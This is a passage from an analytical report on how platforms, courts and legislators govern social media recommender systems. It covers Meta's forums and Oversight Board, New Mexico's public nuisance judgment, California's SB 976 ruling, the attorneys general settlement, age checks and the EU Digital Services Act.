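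The hardest problem is harm to third parties. Someone who enjoys a video mocking a classmate has no reason to filter it out. If the classmate adds her own name to a keyword filter, she stops seeing the abuse while everyone else at school still sees it. The filter may spare her some distress, but it doesn't change what the others think of her or how they treat her.

A supporter of user choice can accept this and propose common rules for harm to others, leaving each user to decide about everything else. That follows Mill's principle, and it seems right for clear cases such as suggesting children to predators. But someone still has to write the common rules and decide whether they cover a hateful post that its readers enjoy.

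### Deciding together

Facebook once let its users vote on its policies, but the result was binding only if 30% of them took part. In the last vote, in December 2012, about 670,000 people voted, out of a billion users. About 88% of the voters opposed the company's proposals, which included abolishing the votes, and Facebook went ahead anyway. The votes covered its terms and privacy policies, not the ranking of posts.

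A citizens' panel avoids the problem of turnout. The organisers choose people at random, give them evidence and time to discuss it, and ask what they think. Such a panel would suit the question of how many lost comments are worth accepting to prevent one case of harassment, which experiments can't answer. Its members could hear from people who had been harassed and from creators whose harmless posts a classifier had demoted.

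Users who disagreed with the panel would still lose posts without consenting, so some paternalism would remain. At least a cross-section of users would decide, instead of a few managers. But a majority can undervalue harm to a minority, and a panel drawn from one country may be a poor judge of what is hateful in another.

Meta has tried something similar. In December 2022, it and Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab brought together more than 6,000 people from 32 countries to discuss bullying and harassment in virtual reality. A later forum was about AI chatbots. Meta chose the subjects and was free to ignore the answers, and neither forum was meant to decide how Facebook or Instagram should order posts.

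Meta's Oversight Board has more independence. Meta funds it through a trust, and since January 2021 it has issued binding decisions on whether particular posts should stay up. It can also recommend policy changes, which Meta may reject.

The board came close to addressing ranking in May 2021, when it reviewed Facebook's suspension of Donald Trump. It asked the company 46 questions, and Facebook declined to answer seven, including how its news feed had affected the visibility of Trump's posts. The board recommended a comprehensive review of whether Facebook's design choices had contributed to the violence of 6 January. In reply, Facebook pointed to its research with outside academics on the 2020 election, the project that later produced the chronological-feed experiments.

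No panel, forum or board appears to have set the weight a large platform gives to a comment, or chosen a pattern it must stop recommending. Individual posts are easier to judge, because each has an author who can appeal and a text that a board can read. To judge a ranking change, a board would need the power to make the company share its A/B tests.

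## What have courts and legislators required of recommender systems?

Unlike Meta's Oversight Board, a court can order a company to hand over its internal tests and change its product. In August 2026, a New Mexico judge limited which people Meta may suggest to which users but did not restrict its ranking. A federal judge let California restrict the ranking of posts for minors. Meta also settled with 52 attorneys general. The European Union has broader rules on recommender systems but enforces them slowly.

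### New Mexico's order

In March, a jury in the New Mexico case against Meta found 75,000 violations of the state's consumer protection law and set a penalty of $375 million. In the second phase of the case, Judge Bryan Biedscheid ruled on 6 August that Facebook and Instagram were a public nuisance, a legal category for activities that harm a whole community, such as polluting its water.

Meta's lawyers compared the company to a polluting factory, arguing that a court could make the factory stop its emissions and repair the damage but couldn't close it down. Judge Biedscheid of the New Mexico First Judicial District Court accepted the comparison. In his judgment, the platforms are the factory, posts and advertisements are its products, and the pollution is psychological harm to children and their sexual exploitation.

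Biedscheid found that Meta had designed features to maximise engagement and that they harmed teenagers. An internal presentation from June 2023 described the ranking for teenagers as "especially driven by engagement terms". Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist, testified that Meta could instead optimise for safety or for what users value over the long run.

The evidence on the size of the harm is less specific. Zachary Ward, an expert witness, estimated that one in ten New Mexico children aged 11 to 17 had a mental health concern they would not have had without social media. By his estimate, these children made up 21% of all those with such a concern, which implies that nearly half the age group had one. Ward drew on published studies and a 2023 survey of students, and could adjust only for the other influences that the survey recorded, so part of the link may exist because unhappy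 teenagers spend more time online. His estimates also cover social media as a whole and don't separate the effects of ranking from those of messages, notifications or the posts themselves.

Meta's experts testified that studies had not definitively shown that social media causes such harm. Biedscheid thought the experts had considered too little of the evidence. To hold Meta liable, he only had to find that it contributed substantially to the harm, and did not have to determine how much of the harm came from its ranking.

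He ordered Meta to pay $567 million into a fund, on top of the jury's penalty, with $420 million of it for treatment. The state had proposed a 15-year programme. Biedscheid cut it to five years and reduced the sum because other companies share responsibility. He also set rules for Facebook and Instagram in New Mexico:

| Feature | Rule for users under 18 |
|---|---|
| Account suggestions | Meta may not suggest a minor's account to an unconnected adult |
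| Messages | Unconnected adults may not message minors |
| Notifications | None from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. or during school hours, with some exceptions |
| Like counts | Hidden unless a parent agrees to show them |
| Time | At most 90 hours a month across both apps |
| Autoplay and infinite scroll | No change |
| Ranking of posts | No change |

The rules last five years. That period stops running during any appeal if Meta posts a bond.

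### Why the judge left the ranking alone

Biedscheid called the state's requests about algorithms "vague and aspirational". He wrote that granting them would be like putting a factory in receivership to reduce its pollution. A more precisely drafted request could avoid this criticism. For example, a court could check whether Meta had stopped ranking posts higher in teenagers' feeds because they were predicted to draw comments.

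Biedscheid's legal objections would be harder to avoid. The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects speech, including an editor's choice of what to publish, from government interference. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act bars treating a website as the publisher or speaker of information somebody else provided. Biedscheid thought the state's requests would probably violate both, because they would directly change how Meta displays content.

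Yet the judge had already ruled that Section 230 did not protect Meta from liability, because the state's claim concerned the platforms' design and not other people's posts. The two rulings are compatible if requiring Meta to pay for a design's effects differs from requiring it to change the design, since paying into a treatment fund doesn't determine which post Meta shows next. But if the court treats the design as Meta's own conduct when assigning blame, it is hard to see why an order to change that design would treat Meta as the publisher of other people's posts.

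In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), one of the cases Biedscheid relied on, a federal appeals court held that Section 230 did not cover TikTok's promotion of a "Blackout Challenge" video to a ten-year-old, who died. The court reasoned that the algorithm's recommendations were TikTok's own expression, which supports Biedscheid's worry about the First Amendment but weakens his worry about Section 230.

He also thought it unfair to restrict only Meta. Most of its rivals also use autoplay, infinite scroll and recommended content, and the restrictions could damage Meta's business. Users might move to a rival, as some seem to have done when researchers hid toxic posts.

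Biedscheid didn't apply this reason to every measure, since the time limit and the notification rule also bind only Meta. These two measures may cost Meta little. The limit is 90 hours a month, or about three hours a day. According to trial testimony, the most active 1% of the state's teenagers on Facebook spend at least 290 minutes a day there, or about 145 hours a month. The limit would restrict them but probably leave most teenagers' use unchanged.

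Meta must explain the risks of its ranking rather than change it. New users under 18 will see a daily information screen for their first 30 days, on subjects such as "rabbit holing" and how to reset the algorithm. This gives teenagers information they may lack, but leaves them to deal with the ranking themselves. Raúl Torrez, the state's attorney general, praised the judgment but complained that decades-old laws still limit his power to protect children, according to Raw Story's *Meta branded 'public nuisance' and bludgeoned with 'historic' $567 million judgment* (2026).

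### Can connections be separated from content?

The ban on suggesting minors to adults addresses a danger that comes from who receives the suggestion, so Meta can comply without judging the content of any post.

The distinction between suggesting accounts and recommending content is less secure in law. An account suggestion on Instagram also directs people to what that account posts, and it uses a name and photographs that the account holder supplied. In *Force v. Facebook* (2019), a federal appeals court in New York held that Section 230 protected Facebook's friend suggestions as well as its content recommendations. One judge dissented, arguing that the law did not cover introducing people to each other. Biedscheid didn't have to follow that court, but Meta could use the majority's reasoning on appeal.

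Content recommendations can also lead adults to minors they do not know. An adult who follows young gymnasts, for example, might find a 14-year-old through a recommended video without Meta suggesting her account. The order prevents much of this by making minors' Instagram accounts private by default. But a teenager can make an account public with a parent's consent. The order bars Meta from recommending that account to strangers, but the ban does not explicitly cover the account's videos.

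Courts have disagreed about whether restricting like counts regulates content. In New Mexico, Judge Biedscheid considered like counts among the features least connected with content and ordered Meta to hide them from minors. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, had already blocked a similar California rule in September 2025. It held that letting parents turn off like counts regulated content, according to EPIC's *Ninth Circuit Rejects NetChoice’s Attack on California’s Addictive Feed Regulation*. That decision doesn't bind New Mexico's courts.

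The suggestion rule is practical because outsiders can check compliance using only the two users' ages and whether they were already connected. This resolves the complaint about vagueness, though not the question of whether the rule is lawful. A legislature can write an equally definite rule about feeds.

### California's limit on personalised feeds

California's Senate Bill 976 (SB 976), passed in 2024, bars services from giving minors an "addictive feed" without a parent's verified consent. The law defines an addictive feed as one that selects or orders users' posts using information about the viewer or their device. Search results, private messages and posts by creators the viewer has asked to see don't count. Services must also let parents limit a child's time on the personalised feed, with a default of one hour a day, and switch the child to a feed that uses no information about them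 except their age.

Meta, Google and TikTok asked a federal court to block these rules. Meta (2025) argued in its complaint that its "expressive choices" affect all its feeds, so restricting the feeds restricts its speech. It relied on *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), in which the US Supreme Court said platforms express themselves when they apply content standards to their main feeds. But the Court left open whether the same is true of feeds that respond only to what users do.

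On 5 August, the day before the New Mexico judgment, Judge Edward Davila refused to block SB 976. *Order Denying Motions for Preliminary Injunction* (Davila, 2026) distinguishes two parts of a recommender. One part applies the company's written standards, for example by excluding hate speech. Davila accepted that this expresses a judgement about what is bad, and SB 976 doesn't restrict it. The other part predicts what each user will like, comment on or finish watching. He called the result a mirror of users' own perceived interests.

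The companies replied that people design these systems and choose their goals. Davila wasn't persuaded. He reasoned that a company may decide to show users whatever will interest them, but a formula applied to each user's data determines what that is. A user's feed can therefore fill with cat videos whether or not executives think cats are good.

Recommender systems only loosely mirror users' interests. Companies choose the ranking weights, which can change a feed even if users' interests stay the same, and Twitter's ranking selected political tweets that readers rated lower than those in a chronological feed. These facts support the companies' argument that they make choices, but weaken any claim that they show people what they want. Davila reasoned that choosing to maximise engagement still doesn't convey a message about any particular post.

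Under his reasoning, a company makes an expressive judgement when it subtracts a penalty for posts about extreme dieting, but not when it ranks only by predicted engagement. States may therefore have the most freedom to regulate the rankings that take least account of harm. But a law that ordered companies to demote dieting videos would regulate content directly, and would probably face a much harder test in court.

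### What SB 976 would change

SB 976 restricts personalisation, which is different from engagement ranking. A service could rank posts by their total number of comments and show every teenager the same list, which could still put an angry post with thousands of replies first. The law's definition appears to allow such a feed because it would use no information about the individual user.

Dropping personalisation can also affect different users in opposite ways, as the random feed on the Indian app TipTop did. That is a reason to measure whether the law improves what minors see.

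The law's definition also refers to pieces of media, so it doesn't clearly cover suggestions of people. A minor could get a chronological feed and still appear in an adult's list of suggested accounts. New Mexico's order protects the minor from that suggestion but doesn't change the feed.

Free-speech groups object to the law on behalf of teenagers as well as companies. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told the appeals court that the law violates minors' right to receive recommended posts from other users (Mackey, 2026, *California’s “Addictive Feeds” Law Violates Teens’ First Amendment Rights*). Calvert (2026), in *A California Showdown Over Platforms’ Expressive Rights*, similarly objects that the law impairs minors' ability to find lawful content efficiently.

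Davila replied that minors can still search. This is true, but searching helps only people who know what to look for. A gay teenager in a small town might find a supportive community through recommendations without knowing what to type. If their parents are hostile, requiring parental consent makes the problem worse. The objection is weaker for a teenager who already follows the accounts they want to see, because the law allows a feed of those accounts.

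Davila's order is preliminary, and he noted that further evidence could show that the rules are unconstitutional. The companies appealed. Later in August, he refused to suspend the rules during the appeal because the companies had not shown that complying would cause them irreparable harm, according to MLex's *Meta, Google, Tiktok lose bid to block California social media law* (2026). MediaPost's *Social Platforms Make New Push To Block Law Restricting Recommendations* (2026) reports that Meta said the restrictions would make Facebook and Instagram "unrecognizable". The companies then asked the Ninth Circuit to block the law, and on 6 October California urged the court to uphold the restrictions, according to MediaPost's *California To Court* (2026).

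### Whose speech is a recommendation?

It is hard for a platform to claim both First Amendment and Section 230 protection for the same recommendation. If the recommendation is the platform's own speech, the First Amendment may protect it, but Section 230 shouldn't, because that law covers only information from others. If it merely passes on users' speech, Section 230 should protect it and the First Amendment shouldn't. Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, argues that Davila's mirror should therefore qualify for Section 230 immunity. His order doesn't discuss the question.

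A court could instead treat engagement ranking as a design choice that is neither the company's message nor the publication of anybody's post, and platforms would then lose both protections. Davila's view of the First Amendment and Biedscheid's view of liability point in that direction, but Biedscheid did not go that far when he considered the remedy.

On 10 August, the Ninth Circuit dismissed Meta's attempt to stop a case brought by state attorneys general. The court said Section 230 can provide a defence against liability but not immunity from being sued, according to Law360's *Meta Loses Appeal Days Before Social Media Trial Begins*. Even if Meta eventually wins, a trial would put internal documents and executives' testimony before the public.

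### The settlement with the states

That trial began in Oakland within days and ended early. On 26 August, Meta agreed to pay up to $17.1 billion to 52 attorneys general from states, territories and the District of Columbia. It denied the allegations and admitted no wrongdoing. *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) describes the main terms. Meta will limit teenagers' daily time and night-time access, hide like counts by default, and prompt heavy users to pause. Teenagers can switch to a chronological feed without personalisation. Meta will also bar certain "cosmetic procedure" filters. Zuckerberg had rejected a permanent ban on such filters as paternalistic in 2020.

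About $12 billion of the money is guaranteed. The other $5 billion or so depends on TikTok, YouTube and Snap agreeing to adopt "substantively equivalent" restrictions on teenagers' use and make comparable payments. If they do, Meta will also extend the night-time block and tighten the daily limit.

This arrangement addresses Biedscheid's concern about binding a single company. Meta accepts the stricter limits only when its main rivals face them too, so it has less reason to fear that teenagers will leave for an app with looser limits. The arrangement also gives the states a financial reason to pursue those rivals. But the stricter protections may never take effect if one of the three refuses them, and teenagers could still move to a service outside the agreement.

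A settlement can include terms that a court might be unable to impose, because the company consents to them. A company can accept a rule to end a lawsuit and still argue that the same rule would be unconstitutional if a legislature imposed it. Meta was challenging California's feed law when it sought court approval for its settlement. Haley Hinkle of Fairplay, a children's advocacy group, therefore went too far when she said that by seeking approval Meta was admitting that the law can regulate platform design.

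The settlement does not change the default ranking objective. Meetali Jain of the advocacy group Tech Justice Law criticised it for relying on parental controls instead of addressing algorithms designed to keep children on the platforms. Jennifer King, a privacy researcher at Stanford, noted that it does not address infinite scroll. An opt-in chronological feed will also have little effect if few teenagers choose it.

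The auditor could matter more than any single limit in the settlement. Meta and a committee of attorneys general must agree on an independent auditor, who will have access to Meta's staff, systems and raw data. Meta must produce a plan to correct any serious weakness the auditor finds, but the auditor's recommendations are otherwise not binding. The auditor checks Meta's compliance with the settlement but does not decide how much engagement Meta should give up for safety. Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute, a group of trust and safety professionals, pointed out that the states will apparently have to keep the reports confidential. Parents and researchers may therefore never see the figures.

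### Everyone's age has to be checked

Rules for minors work only if a platform can identify minors, which requires assessing adults as well. In March 2024, New Mexico had about 195,000 monthly Instagram users aged 13 to 17 and just over a million adult users. If an age model wrongly classed 2% of the adults as minors and 5% of the teenagers as adults, about 20,600 adults would face restrictions meant for children, and about 9,800 teenagers would go without protection.

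The adults could prove their age, but they would have to give up some privacy. Some people use social media under a false name for good reasons, such as hiding from a violent former partner, and may not want to give Meta an identity document, while others don't have one.

Checking children's ages is even harder, because US privacy law restricts the collection of data from those under 13. Biedscheid concluded that he couldn't order Meta to ask children for personal data, even to find out their age. He also rejected the state's suggestion that the youngest users could obtain identification or ask a judge to determine their age. Instead, he adopted Meta's proposed measures, though he called them "far from ideal or sufficient". Meta must improve its age estimates, ask for proof from users it thinks are under 13, and give users a way to appeal.

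The settlement gives Meta a year to start distinguishing children under 13, teenagers and adults with a specified accuracy. Until 1 January 2027, California's SB 976 applies only when a company actually knows that a user is a minor. From then on, companies must follow the state's rules for assessing age.

### The European Union

The EU's Digital Services Act protects adults as well as children, and four of its articles bear directly on recommendation:

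- Article 27 requires online platforms to explain in their terms the main criteria behind their recommendations and why some count more than others. If a platform offers several rankings, users must be able to switch between them easily.
- Article 34 requires the largest platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to assess the risks their services create every year. These include risks to children, mental health, elections and fundamental rights, and the assessment must consider the recommender system.
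- Article 35 requires those platforms to reduce the risks they find by reasonable, proportionate and effective measures, which can include changing the recommender.
- Article 38 requires them to offer at least one version of each recommender that isn't based on profiling the user.

Articles 27 and 38 mostly give users information and a choice. Article 38 doesn't require a chronological feed, so a platform can comply by offering a list of whatever is popular. Articles 34 and 35 go further than either American ruling because they can apply to the ranking objective. If a company finds that rewarding comments spreads abuse, it may have to reduce that reward. But the Act doesn't say how much engagement a company must give up, and the company makes the first assessment of its own risks.

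The European Commission's 2025 guidelines on protecting minors advise platforms to rely more on what children say they want to see and less on what their behaviour suggests. This would change the criteria for ranking content, which a time limit would not. The guidelines aren't binding, but the Commission uses them to judge whether a platform is meeting its duties to children.

Enforcement has moved slowly. The Commission opened proceedings against TikTok in February 2024 and against Meta that May, both partly over addictive design and "rabbit hole" effects. In February 2026, it reached a preliminary view that TikTok's infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and highly personalised recommender broke the law. It said TikTok had not properly assessed the harm these features could do, and suggested effective screen-time breaks and changes to the recommender. TikTok rejected the findings. A company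 can respond to preliminary findings and doesn't have to change anything because of them. In a final decision, the Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

Users and campaigners can also bring court cases under the Act without waiting for the Commission. The Amsterdam case that gave Dutch users a lasting choice of feed took only months, but it dealt with a specific option that a court could easily describe. Deciding whether a whole recommender does enough to reduce harm takes far more evidence, most of which the company holds.

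The Commission has also been preparing a Digital Fairness Act, a consumer protection law that would deal with addictive design and manipulative interfaces. It scheduled the proposal for the last quarter of 2026. A proposal has no legal force until the European Parliament and the member states agree on a text, which usually takes more than a year, and companies normally get more time after that to comply.
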